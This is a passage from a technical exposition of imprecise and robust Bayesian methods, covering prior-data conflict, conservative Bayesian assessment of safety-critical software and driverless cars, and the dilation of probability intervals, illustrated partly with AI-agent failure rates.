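With the rectangular set, any observed frequency outside the range of prior means counts as a conflict, however few the trials. In *On Prior-Data Conflict in Predictive Bernoulli Inferences*, Walter, Augustin and Coolen (2011) call it "somewhat picky" to see a conflict in 7 successes out of 10 when the highest prior mean is 0.6. A single trial almost always conflicts with the prior, since its observed frequency can only be 0 or 1.

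This matters for rare failures because, with fewer than 20 trials, no possible result for the AI agent gives a frequency between 0.01 and 0.05, so the model registers a conflict whatever happens. With 20 trials and no failures, it registers a slight conflict that adds 0.005 of width, although the result isn't surprising, since every prior in the set gave it a probability of at least 39%. Four or more failures would be much more surprising. The prior with mean 0.05 and strength 10 gave them a probability of about 8%, and the prior with mean 0.01 and strength 100 gave them about 0.06%.

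In the same 2011 paper, Walter and colleagues try a different approach that combines two analyses, one based on expert opinion and the other on near-ignorance. The analyst averages their results using every weight from 0 to 1 and reports the lowest and highest values. Suppose the experts' opinion about the agent counts as much as observing 3 failures in 100 trials. After 4 failures in 20 trials, the informed analysis gives 0.058 to 0.066 and the near-ignorance analysis gives 0.190 to 0.238, so the combined range is 0.058 to 0.238. The combined range always contains the observed frequency, which is 0.2 here.

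The drawback is that expert opinion can no longer make the answer more precise. When no failures are observed, the combined range is 0 to 0.048, the same range that near-ignorance gives without any experts. Restricting the weight, for example to between 0.5 and 1, gives the experts some influence in every case, but then the range no longer always contains the observed frequency.

### Boat-shaped sets

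A rectangular set gives no extra precision when the data agree especially well with the experts. If the prior means run from 0.3 to 0.7, frequencies of 0.5 and 0.69 produce the same width. Walter and Coolen designed a set that also becomes more precise when the data fall near the middle of the experts' range.

Walter and Coolen plot each beta prior by its strength and by half the difference between its imaginary successes and failures. Each success moves every prior one unit to the right and half a unit up, and each failure moves every prior one unit to the right and half a unit down, so the whole set slides across the chart without changing shape. Priors with equal means lie on straight lines that fan out from the point on the left where the strength is zero. They compare the range of means to the shadow the set would cast if a lamp were at that point. The shadow shrinks as the set moves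 away from the lamp. A long, thin set casts a small shadow when it points at the lamp and a larger one when it is turned sideways.

Their set is shaped like a boat, with a pointed bow at the weakest prior and a flat stern at the strongest. If the data agree with the centre of the experts' range, the range of posterior means narrows quickly. If the data conflict with it, the spread of prior strengths makes the posterior range wider. In one of their examples, the strengths run from 1 to 22 and the prior means from about 0.32 to 0.68. The posterior ranges after ten trials are as follows:

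| Successes in 10 trials | Rectangular set | Boat-shaped set |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.53 to 0.97 | 0.63 to 0.95 |

With five successes, the boat's range is less than half as wide as the rectangle's. The boat's range is three times as wide with ten successes as with five, so it still widens sharply when the data contradict the experts.

But the boat lies inside the rectangle, so all of its extra precision comes from leaving priors out. At strength 22, for example, the rectangle includes prior means from 0.32 to 0.68, while the boat includes only those from about 0.45 to 0.55. An analyst who thinks a confident expert could reasonably hold a mean of 0.35 cannot justify using the narrower range. The shape is also hard to discuss with experts, because two of its parameters describe the curve of the hull and don't directly express opinions. Walter and Coolen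 leave open how to elicit them.

### Common-cause failures and system reliability

Engineers have used rectangular sets mainly for rare failures in systems with spare components. A system with four identical pumps is safe as long as they don't all fail together, so analysts most need to know what share of failures involve several components at once. These *common-cause failures* are rare, and the records often contain no case in which every component failed.

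Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models*, analyse a system of four components with 36 recorded failure events. One component failed in 35 of them, and two failed in the other. Before seeing the data, the analyst expected 0.5% of failure events to involve all four components. With a prior strength of 10, the data lower this estimate to 0.1%. A uniform prior gives 2.5%, more than twenty times as much. With a strength of 2, a common choice in the imprecise Dirichlet model, the analyst's own prior gives only 0.02%. Troffaes and colleagues reject this choice because the estimate falls too fast when no such events are observed.

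They let the strength vary from 1 to 10 instead and obtain these ranges:

| Components that failed | Events | Prior mean | Posterior range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35 | 0.950 | 0.967 to 0.972 |
| Two | 1 | 0.030 | 0.0278 to 0.0283 |
| Three | 0 | 0.015 | 0.0004 to 0.0033 |
| Four | 0 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.0011 |

The ranges are narrow where there are data and span almost a factor of ten where there are none, which seems right. For safety, though, the upper end matters most, and this is 0.0011, the same result that the single prior with strength 10 gives. The range is also far below the uniform prior's 0.025, because the analyst varied only the strength and kept each prior mean fixed. Replacing the mean for four components with an interval from 0 to 0.005 lowers the bottom of the range to zero and leaves the top unchanged.

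Troffaes and colleagues' second example uses invented but realistic figures for two power lines that supply the same customers in the north-east of England. The customers lose power only when both lines fail. National statistics suggest that between 10% and 20% of failures affect both lines. In the example, 3 of the 11 failures over 12 years (27%) were double. Using prior strengths from 1 to 4 for the share of double failures, they conclude that the expected rate of double failures is between 0.19 and 0.24 a year.

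That range would have been wider if they had treated both inputs alike. The other input was the failure rate of each line, for which the national range was 0.175 to 0.525 a year. The two lines failed 14 times in 24 line-years, or 0.58 a year, which again conflicts with the prior range. But for this rate they fixed the prior strength at three years of data to keep the calculation simple. The resulting range, 0.538 to 0.577, is as narrow as it would have been if the lines had failed at the expected rate.

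In their paper on system reliability, Walter and Coolen apply the method to component lifetimes. Their set of priors allows expected lifetimes from 9 to 11 weeks and prior strengths from 2 to 5. If two components fail after 10 and 11 weeks, the posterior estimates correspond to mean lifetimes of 9.1 to 10.5 weeks. If they fail after 1 and 2 weeks, the range is 6.4 to 9.3 weeks, which is wider than the prior range.

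They then model a simplified car brake system with a master cylinder, a hand brake, four wheel cylinders and four brake pads. Before any data, the probability that the system survives for 10 time units lies between 0.03% and 6.91%. In each of three invented scenarios, two wheel cylinders and two pads fail, and only the timing differs. The bounds on the system's future reliability are tightest when these parts fail about when the expert expected, wider when they fail surprisingly early, and widest when they fail surprisingly late. Early failures widen the bounds less than late ones partly because the system has been running for only 2 time units, which gives little information about the remaining parts. These scenarios show that the method works as intended on a system of several parts, but nobody has checked the bounds against the lifetimes of real brakes.

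### One prior that can give way

A Bayesian can also account for conflict between the prior and the data with a single prior. The oldest method, which dates to de Finetti in 1961, is to give the prior heavy tails so that extreme values are never too improbable. If the data point to an extreme value, the posterior follows the data instead of settling halfway between the data and the prior.

How completely a prior discards an expert opinion that conflicts with the data depends on the prior's tails. Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, shows this for models that predict one quantity from several others. The usual choice, the Student distribution, discards a conflicting opinion only partly, although what remains has little effect in large samples. A distribution that matches the normal curve over its central 95% but has much heavier tails discards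 the opinion completely when the expert was wrong about the location but only moderately confident. This second prior fails when the expert was far too confident, so Gagnon proposes a third, with constant tails, to handle that case too.

Mixing the experts' prior with a vague one has a similar effect. Suppose the developer of the AI agent gives 90% of the weight to a beta prior with mean 0.03 and strength 100, and 10% to a uniform prior in case the experts are wrong. After no failures in 20 trials, the posterior mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.015. If four of the 20 trials fail instead, the weight on the uniform prior rises to 48%, the posterior mean is 0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.105. So a single prior can signal a conflict, although the plain beta prior could not.

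The mixture also uses information that generalized Bayes' rule does not. In the rectangular set, the lower end of the range after four failures, 0.042, comes from the prior with mean 0.01 and strength 100. Exactly four failures were 64 times as probable under the prior with mean 0.05 and strength 10, yet the two priors count equally under generalized Bayes' rule. Bayesians have a strong objection that this wastes evidence.

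The mixture, however, needs a precise weight for the possibility that the experts are wrong, and with only 20 trials that choice matters a lot. If the developer gives the uniform prior 1% of the weight instead of 10%, the posterior mean after four failures falls from 0.14 to 0.07. Heavy-tailed priors also settle every conflict in favour of the data. Gagnon assumes that the data and the model can be trusted, but acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. Walter (2013), in *Generalized Bayesian Inference under Prior-Data Conflict*, points out that a conflict may equally mean that the measurements were biased. If a fault in the test software caused some of the agent's four failures, it would be a mistake to use a prior that the data quickly override.

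The mixture is probably the better estimate for a developer who trusts the trial records and can defend a weight. The rectangular set is more useful as a warning, and its inventors partly accept this. Walter and Coolen say an analyst can choose to use the method only to detect a conflict, and then reconsider any part of the model.

### Choosing the range of strengths

Few experts can say directly how many observations their opinion should count for, let alone give a lowest and a highest number, so Troffaes and colleagues ask about imaginary data instead. For the highest number, they ask how many single-component failures in a row would make the expert halve the upper probability of a multiple failure. For the lowest, they ask how many multiple failures in a row would make the expert halve the lower probability of a single-component failure. The answers were 10 and 1, which means an expert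 would be slow to stop fearing multiple failures but quick to abandon the assumption that components fail one at a time.

The same questions cast doubt on the strengths chosen for the AI agent. The highest strength of 100 seems reasonable, because it means that 100 trials without a failure would halve the upper probability of failure from 0.05 to 0.025. The lowest strength of 10 means that it would take ten harmful failures in a row to halve the lower probability of a harmless trial, but most people would lose confidence in the agent much sooner. In the paper with the 16 components, Walter and colleagues recommend a lowest strength of 1 or 2.

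The choice makes no difference while the data agree with the experts, because the lowest strength then has no effect on the range. After four failures in 20 trials, it determines the upper end:

| Lowest strength | Posterior range after four failures |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.042 to 0.193 |
| 10 | 0.042 to 0.150 |
| 50 | 0.042 to 0.093 |

The objection that strengths are hard to elicit is strongest when the data contradict the experts, which is when the method is supposed to help. Imaginary data reduce the difficulty but don't remove it. A developer who reports 0.15 as the upper value should also report 0.193.

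A deeper problem is that prior strength sets both how much the experts count against the data and how wide the posterior range is. For the AI agent, a fixed strength of 10 gives a width of 0.013 after 20 trials, and a fixed strength of 100 gives 0.033. So the more the analyst trusts the experts' range, the less precise the answer becomes, even when the data agree with the experts. Walter and colleagues identified this problem in their 2011 paper and thought it unavoidable for sets of this kind, so they tried the weighted combination of two analyses, where a separate weight controls the reaction to conflict.

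## Partly specified priors and the worst-case posterior

Engineers who assess safety-critical software can often state a simpler belief than a prior strength, such as 90% confidence that a shutdown system fails on at most one in a thousand demands (occasions when the software has to act). In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only a few such probabilities. The set of priors contains every distribution that agrees with them, and the assessor reports the least favourable end of the posterior range.

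The method grew out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The plant's protection software was supposed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The regulators eventually accepted one in 1,000. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall an informal argument from that time and work out when it is justified. The argument was that someone who is fairly confident of the stronger figure can safely treat the weaker one as true.

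### Why the worst prior sits on a few points

Let x be the unknown probability of failure per demand, L(x) the likelihood of the test results, and q(x) the chance of some bad outcome if the failure probability is x. The assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into k intervals and gives each one a probability pᵢ. The problem is then to

maximize E[q(x)L(x)] / E[L(x)] over all priors that give interval i the probability pᵢ.

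By Bayes' rule, the posterior chance of the bad outcome is E[q(x)L(x)]/E[L(x)]. It exceeds c exactly when E[(q(x) − c)L(x)] is positive. Each interval contributes pᵢ times the average of (q − c)L over that interval. An average cannot exceed the largest value, so moving all of an interval's probability to the point where (q − c)L is largest never lowers the total. This holds for every c, so with k intervals we can find the worst case by searching only priors that put all their probability on at most k points.

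Nobody believes that a failure probability must be one of two or three exact numbers. Salako and Muhammad explain that a prior limited to such values is only one that the assessor's beliefs don't rule out, rather than a description of those beliefs, and that which prior is worst depends on the test results.

### Two intervals and a run of clean tests

Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.001 and says nothing else about the prior. Before any tests, the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1009, which is its value when the prior puts 90% of its probability at 0.001 and the other 10% at 1.

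Clean runs, meaning tests without a failure, rule out software that always fails. A higher failure probability makes the next failure more likely but the clean record less likely, so the worst point z for the 10% is a compromise. After n clean runs, the worst case is the largest value, over all z above 0.001, of

[0.9 × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [0.9 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − z)ⁿ].

| Clean runs | Worst point for the 10% | Worst-case chance of failure on the next demand |
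|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.101 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.0029 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 0.0014 |
| 1,000 | 0.0020 | 0.00104 |

The first 20 runs have most of the effect on the bound. For the same 20 runs, the imprecise beta model with s = 1 gave an upper bound of 0.048, about sixteen times higher than the bound from the partly specified prior. The whole difference comes from the assessor's 90% confidence, so the evidence for that number deserves at least as much scrutiny as the tests.

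The worst case never falls below 0.001, however many clean runs follow, because the assessor has not said how the 90% is spread between 0 and 0.001. To fix this, Bishop and colleagues give some probability to the software being fault-free. In one of their examples, the assessor is 90% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.0005, and after 1,000 clean runs the worst case is 0.00054. If 50 of those 90 percentage points are assigned to the software being fault-free, the worst case falls to 0.00019. Bishop and colleagues think experts can judge more easily whether simple, carefully verified software is fault-free than whether complex software has a tiny failure probability.

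In the two-interval example, a single failure raises the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand to 1. The 90% might all be at exactly zero, which the failure rules out, and the remaining 10% might be arbitrarily close to 1. Salako and Muhammad argue that this result, which looks absurd for software that has passed hundreds of other tests, shows how little the assessor has claimed. To get a useful answer after a failure, an assessor needs at least three intervals and must be able to say that the software is probably very reliable but not perfect.

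### A general solution

For years, researchers solved these problems one special case at a time. In November 2025, Salako and Muhammad published an explicit solution for any number of intervals and any record of independent successes and failures. It covers the claim that the software will handle the next m demands without failing. The worst prior puts each interval's probability at one end of the interval, except in at most one interval, where the probability is at an interior point. The assessor can find that point by solving an equation instead of searching through priors. If failures have occurred, the intervals with the lowest failure rates have their probability at the lower end, where those failures would have been least likely. This reduces the posterior weight on those intervals as much as possible.

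Salako and Muhammad compare this with a single uniform prior. The software must have a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. They keep only the uniform prior's probabilities for failure rates below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. The table gives the total number of demands needed, including the failures.

| Failures observed | Uniform prior | Worst prior with the same three probabilities |
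|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

With no failures, the uniform prior reduces the testing needed by about nine tenths. That saving comes entirely from the prior's flat shape within the three intervals, and an assessor may have chosen that shape only for convenience. If the assessor can justify probabilities for more, narrower intervals, the worst case moves closer to the result from the single prior.

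### Fatality-free miles for driverless cars

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to autonomous vehicles. The assessor wants 95% confidence that a vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than American human drivers did in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the vehicle is at least a hundred times safer than that, and certain that its death rate is at least 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since a tyre or an engine can always fail.

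With these priors, the vehicle must drive 69 million miles without a fatality. A RAND Corporation analysis using classical statistics required 275 million. If the assessor's initial confidence is 10% instead of 90%, the conservative method requires 476 million.

Driving 69 million miles without a death is weak evidence of safety on its own, because a vehicle exactly as dangerous as a human driver would have a 47% chance of doing the same. It is enough here because the assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the claim and needs 19 to 1, so the miles only have to roughly double the odds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial 90% confidence, which the assessor needs before the car reaches a public road, could come from simulations or from checks on a simple backup system that stops the car safely. The weakest point of the argument is the assumption that such evidence can support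 90% confidence in a rate of one death per nine billion miles.

Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271 million miles when Slashdot published *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That is nearly four times the distance required under the strong prior, almost exactly RAND's figure, and just over half the distance required under the weak prior. These thresholds apply only to miles without a fatality. After one death, Zhao and colleagues' formula raises the requirement under the strong prior from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, because the 90% then moves to the lower limit of 10⁻¹⁵, where a death is almost impossible. The limit has no effect when there are no deaths, but after one death, raising it to 10⁻¹² would reduce the requirement to about 920 million miles.

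The prior matters much less for crashes of all kinds than for deaths, because crashes are far more common. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million Waymo miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo therefore had about 64 crashes, while human drivers at the 2013 rate would cause an average of about 0.5 deaths over the same distance.

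Manufacturers also update their software as the miles accumulate, so some of the evidence concerns older versions. Zhao and colleagues consider a new version whose predecessor has driven 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, the new version needs 19 million miles of its own. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. The assessor had direct confidence in the old version's safety but can judge the new version only by comparison with the old one.

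### The worst case and the gap between bounds

Robust Bayesian analysis looks at the width of the posterior range, while conservative inference uses only its worst end. In the two-interval example, the chance of failure after 20 clean runs lies between 0 and 0.0029, and a conservative assessor compares 0.0029 with the highest acceptable value. Salako and Muhammad describe this as a special case of maximin choice, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best.

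The two approaches can lead to different conclusions. A range from 0.020 to 0.021 is very robust, but both ends would be unacceptable for a reactor's protection system. The range from 0 to 0.0029 leaves the best estimate almost undetermined in relative terms, but it is good enough if the limit is 0.005. If an assessor reports only the upper end, 0.0029, readers cannot tell whether the test results supported that value or whether it was the worst value the assessor could not exclude.

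### Each claim has its own worst prior

A prior that is conservative for one claim may be optimistic for another. Suppose the assessor wants to know, after 20 clean runs, how confident to be that the failure probability is at most 0.001. The prior that was worst for the next demand, with its 10% at 0.050, gives 96%, because a failure probability of 0.050 would probably have caused a failure in the tests. But the worst case is 90%, the same as before testing, and comes from putting the 10% just above 0.001, where the clean runs are almost as likely as at 0.001. No number of clean runs can raise this worst case above 90%, although the same 20 runs greatly reduced the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand.

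A prior chosen out of caution can lead to an optimistic posterior. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers an assessor who is certain that a new system is more reliable than the old one. Using the distribution for the old system's failure probability as the prior for the new one seems cautious, but after tests without failures the result is optimistic. Such tests count most heavily against high failure probabilities, so a prior that looks worse before the data can lead to a better posterior.

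### Doubts about independent tests

All of these calculations assume that tests are independent, given the failure probability. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, relax this assumption with a model that has two unknowns, the probability of failure on a demand and the probability that one failure is followed by another. The tests are independent if these probabilities are equal, but if the second is larger, failures cluster and so do successes. In the extreme case, every test repeats the first result, so a million failure-free tests are no better evidence than one.

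The target in the example is a failure probability of at most 0.0001. The assessor has a complete prior for the failure probability, assigns a 5% chance to positive dependence between tests and 5% to negative dependence, and leaves the rest of the joint prior unspecified. At first, the worst-case confidence that the system meets the target stays close to the ordinary Bayesian confidence. As tests without failures accumulate, the ordinary confidence approaches certainty, while the worst-case confidence peaks and then falls towards zero.

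A simpler example shows why. Suppose a prior gives 95% probability to independent tests with a failure probability of 0.0001, and 5% to completely dependent tests with a failure probability of 0.001. Under dependence, a clean record of any length has a probability of 99.9%. Under independence, the probability of n clean tests is 0.9999ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows. A long clean record therefore favors dependence, and the probability of independence falls to 87% after 10,000 clean tests and 11% after 50,000.

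The fall to zero depends on excluding the possibility that the software is perfect. If the assessor gives some probability to a failure rate of exactly zero, a long record without failures has another good explanation, and the two answers agree much better in Salako and Zhao's preliminary results. Their warning still matters in practice, because tests can be unrepresentatively easy and a faulty checking program can miss failures. Negative dependence, by contrast, made no visible difference when there were no failures.

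### When a more detailed record makes the worst case worse

Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that the amount of detail in a test record can also matter, using a driverless car's safety monitor as their example. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. The assessor is 90% confident that the two failure probabilities add up to at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. After a long period without failures, the monitor fails once.

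If the log records only that a failure happened, enough further clean operation restores the assessor's confidence to 95%. If the log also gives the type of failure, the worst-case confidence drops to zero and no amount of clean operation restores it. For example, the 90% might all belong to monitors that fail only by missing dangers, and a false alarm would rule those out. The same argument applies to a missed danger. The assessor can avoid this result by setting a minimum probability for each type of failure, if there is evidence for one.

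Salako and Muhammad conclude that a log without failure types can make a supposedly conservative claim dangerously optimistic. One could object that the zero depends on a far-fetched prior, and that learning more about a failure should not always leave an assessor worse off. Puzzlingly, as in dilation, the worst case falls when the log shows the failure's type, whichever type it is.

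## Dilation and the conditions that produce it

An observation *dilates* an event if, whatever the result, the event's new probability interval extends beyond the old one at both ends. For an event A and an observation with possible results B₁, B₂ and so on, the condition is

lower P(A | Bᵢ) < lower P(A) ≤ upper P(A) < upper P(A | Bᵢ), for every result Bᵢ.

In a weaker form of dilation, each result has to move only one end of the probability interval outward, and the other end may stay where it was. A single distribution has no interval to widen, and a result that raises an event's probability must be balanced by another that lowers it. With a set of distributions, an analyst can know before seeing the result that the event's probability will become less precise.

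Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld raised the problem with I. J. Good, who had argued in 1967 that free information is always worth having before a decision. Good replied in his 1974 paper "A little learning can be dangerous". Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of dilation in 1993.

### Two tosses of a fair coin

Pedersen and Wheeler's *Demystifying Dilation* works through the standard example, which is Walley's, in detail. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first. Nobody knows how strong the dependence is or which way it goes. Each toss on its own has a probability of exactly 1/2 of landing heads.

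Let p be the probability that both tosses land heads. It can be anything from 0 to 1/2. The chance of heads on the second toss is then

p / 0.5 = 2p if the first lands heads, and (0.5 − p) / 0.5 = 1 − 2p if it lands tails.

As p runs from 0 to 1/2, both expressions take every value between 0 and 1. So the probability of heads on the second toss is exactly 1/2 before the first toss, and widens to the whole interval from 0 to 1 whether the first toss lands heads or tails.

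At one extreme of the set of priors, the second toss always matches the first, and at the other it is always the opposite. Before the first toss, both hypotheses give heads on the second toss a probability of 1/2. After the first toss, one hypothesis makes heads certain on the second and the other makes tails certain. In a comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Constantinos Goutis described this uncertainty as present from the start. The set was always imprecise about the two tosses jointly, even though it gave heads on the second toss alone a probability of exactly 1/2.

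*Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) gives a more natural case of dilation. A trial randomly assigns one of two patients to treatment I and the other to treatment II. Before the assignment, each patient has a 1/2 probability of improving more than the other. After the assignment, if nobody knows anything about the treatments or the patients, that probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

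### A warning flag with an unknown meaning

Suppose an evaluator assigns a probability of 0.1 to a new AI system causing a certain harm. A pre-release test flags half of all such systems, but nobody has checked whether flagged systems are more harmful or less harmful than unflagged ones.

Let j be the probability that the system is both harmful and flagged. It can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, the total probability of harm. The probability of harm is j/0.5 if the flag appears and (0.1 − j)/0.5 if it does not. Each of these ranges from 0 to 0.2, so the evaluator's probability of harm widens from exactly 0.1 to the interval from 0 to 0.2 whether or not the flag appears.

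The two intervals are linked. If harm has probability 0.2 with a flag, it must have probability 0 without one, because the two probabilities must average 0.1. A reader who saw only the two intervals might wrongly conclude that the system could have a 0.2 chance of harm in both cases.

A rarer flag also causes dilation, but less evenly. If the flag appears for only 5% of systems, the probability of harm ranges from 0 to 1 with a flag and from 0.053 to 0.105 without one, so most evaluators would see only a slightly wider interval.

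Even modest knowledge of what the flag means changes the result. Suppose the test flags half of harmless systems and somewhere between 50% and 90% of harmful ones. The probability of harm is then 0.10 to 0.17 with a flag and 0.02 to 0.10 without one. This is dilation in the weaker form, and it's hardly puzzling, because a flag never lowers the probability of harm and its absence never raises it. *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test* (2026) proves that a test of uncertain accuracy dilates every starting interval, in this weaker sense, exactly when its possible accuracies include one that makes it useless and at least one that doesn't. A validation study showing that the test flags at least 60% of harmful systems would therefore end the dilation, even if the exact figure stayed uncertain.

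### The part played by independence

Seidenfeld and Wasserman's first theorem is that a closed, convex set of distributions can dilate an event only if one of them makes the event and the observation independent. In the flag example, that distribution has j = 0.05.

Suppose an observation has two possible results, flag or no flag, and no distribution in the convex set makes harm and the flag independent. The set contains a continuous path between any two of its distributions, and the association between harm and the flag cannot change sign along that path without passing through zero. All the distributions must therefore agree on the direction of the association. If they all associate the flag with harm, the absence of a flag lowers the probability of harm under every one of them. The upper end of the probability range then falls, so there is no dilation.

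A set of priors can contain a distribution that makes harm and the flag independent and still not dilate. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show why with a set made up of two distributions and their weighted averages. Suppose one expert gives harm a probability of 0.08 and thinks the flag is a sign of safety, while another gives it 0.12 and thinks the flag is a sign of danger. Both give the flag a probability of 0.5. For each expert, let γ be the difference between the probability of "harmful and flagged" and its value under independence.

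| γ | Before the test | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.14 | exactly 0.10 |
| 0.03 | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.14 |

With γ = 0.01, the experts disagree about what the flag means but agree completely when it is absent. Dilation occurs only if γ exceeds 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02, where 0.04 is the gap between their probabilities of harm and 0.5 is the larger probability of no flag. The disagreement about the association must therefore be large compared with the disagreement about harm. Wasserman and Seidenfeld express this as an index of how far the two distributions are from independence, and later studies related the amount of dilation to similar indices in many robust Bayesian models.

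A stronger condition guarantees dilation. The lower end of the event's probability range must fall whatever the result if, for each possible result, the event becomes less probable under at least one of the distributions that initially give it its lowest probability. The upper end must rise if, for each possible result, the event becomes more probable under at least one of the distributions that initially give it its highest probability. The warning flag example meets both requirements because every distribution in the set gives harm the same initial probability, 0.1, and the set includes associations in both directions.

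If the events are independent under every distribution in the set, conditioning on one does not change the probability of the other, so there is no dilation. Pedersen and Wheeler argue that several well-known examples of dilation seem paradoxical only because their inventors describe two events as independent and then use a set that allows them to be dependent.

An analyst can also accidentally lose independence by storing only the lower and upper probability of each event and discarding the set of distributions. Suppose harm has a probability of 0.05 to 0.15, a flag has a probability of 0.4 to 0.6, and the two are independent under every distribution in the set. Updating the set leaves the probability of harm at 0.05 to 0.15. But the stored bounds also allow distributions in which harm and the flag are dependent, so updating from the bounds widens the range to 0.034 to 0.205, whether or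 not the flag appears. *Independence with Lower and Upper Probabilities* (2013) shows that such bounds can preserve independence only in degenerate cases.

### How a coin can dilate any set

Seidenfeld and Wasserman also proved that if a set gives even one event an imprecise probability, adding suitable independent coins produces dilation. Stewart and Nielsen describe the simplest version in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*. An event G has probability 0.1 under one distribution and 0.9 under another, and a fair coin is independent of G under both. Let M be the event that either G occurs and the coin lands heads, or G does not occur and the coin lands tails. M has probability 1/2 under both distributions. If the coin lands heads, M occurs if and only if G does, so its probability becomes 0.1 under the first distribution and 0.9 under the second. If the coin lands tails, these two values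 are swapped.

This works with a single coin because the interval for G extends to both sides of 1/2. When an interval doesn't, a second, biased coin can shift it so that it does. The AI agent's chance of failure on its next trial was between 0.01 and 0.05. If the second coin lands heads with probability 0.48, then the event E, "the agent fails or the second coin lands heads", has a probability between 0.485 and 0.506. The event "the fair coin lands heads if and only if E occurs" has a probability of exactly 1/2, but this widens to 0.485 to 0.506 if the fair coin lands heads and 0.494 to 0.515 if it lands tails.

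Dilation is therefore unavoidable for anyone who uses imprecise probabilities and accepts that fair coins exist. But the theorem guarantees only that some event dilates, and here no developer would care about that event, whose interval is only 0.021 wide. Wasserman and Seidenfeld admitted having no measure of how often dilation affects the events people want to know about. They did know of real cases, including one in an expert system, a program that applies stored expert knowledge.

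### Contamination and density-ratio neighbourhoods

Robust Bayesian analysts often start with one base distribution and include every distribution close to it. Whether the resulting set tends to dilate depends on how they define "close".

A *contamination neighbourhood* contains every mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ, where P is the base distribution, ε is a fixed share such as 10%, and Q is any distribution at all. If A and B are independent under P and neither is certain or impossible, observing whether B occurs dilates A for every ε above zero. Suppose harm has a probability of 0.1 under P, a test flag has a probability of 0.5, and the two are independent. With 10% contamination, the probability of harm ranges from 0.09 to 0.19 before the test and from 0.082 to 0.264 after it, whether or not the flag appears.

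The interval widens because Q can put all its probability on whichever result occurs. Before the test, the contamination is 10% of the total. After a flag, about half of the base distribution drops out but all of the contamination can remain, so its share can rise to 0.10/0.55, or about 18%. The analyst is then allowing for nearly twice the 10% error they intended.

A sufficiently informative flag prevents the dilation. Let d = P(A and B) − P(A)P(B) measure the association between harm (A) and a flag (B) under the base distribution. If d is positive, dilation occurs only when ε exceeds both d/[P(A)P(not B)] and d/[P(not A)P(B)]. For example, if half of cases are flagged and the base distribution gives harm a probability of 0.12 with a flag and 0.08 without one, then d = 0.01 and ε must exceed 0.2. Total variation neighbourhoods, which limit how far the probability of any event can differ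 from its value under the base distribution, are also prone to dilation.

The members of a *density-ratio neighbourhood* may reweight the base distribution, but the factor applied to one possibility may be at most k times the factor applied to any other. The odds of an event, P(A)/P(not A), can then be at most k times higher or lower than the base odds. Conditioning removes some possibilities without changing the relative weights of those that remain, so the same limit of k applies afterwards. Both ends of the interval therefore rise or fall with the base odds, so dilation, which requires the ends to move in opposite directions, cannot occur.

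| Set, and the base probability of harm with and without a flag | Before | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% contamination, 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.090 to 0.190 | 0.082 to 0.264 | 0.082 to 0.264 |
| 10% contamination, 0.12 and 0.08 | 0.090 to 0.190 | 0.098 to 0.280 | 0.065 to 0.247 |
| Density ratio up to 2, 0.10 and 0.10 | 0.053 to 0.182 | 0.053 to 0.182 | 0.053 to 0.182 |
| Density ratio up to 2, 0.12 and 0.08 | 0.053 to 0.182 | 0.064 to 0.214 | 0.042 to 0.148 |

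Among neighbourhoods of a uniform distribution that treat all regions of equal size alike, only density-ratio neighbourhoods are immune to dilation. Wasserman and Seidenfeld conclude that "the shape, not the size" of the set matters. An analyst should still have a better reason for choosing density-ratio neighbourhoods than avoiding dilation. With k = 2, the set excludes any strong link between the flag and harm unless the base distribution already contains one, and an evaluator who knows nothing about the flag has no grounds for excluding such a link.

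### Ordinary data and large samples

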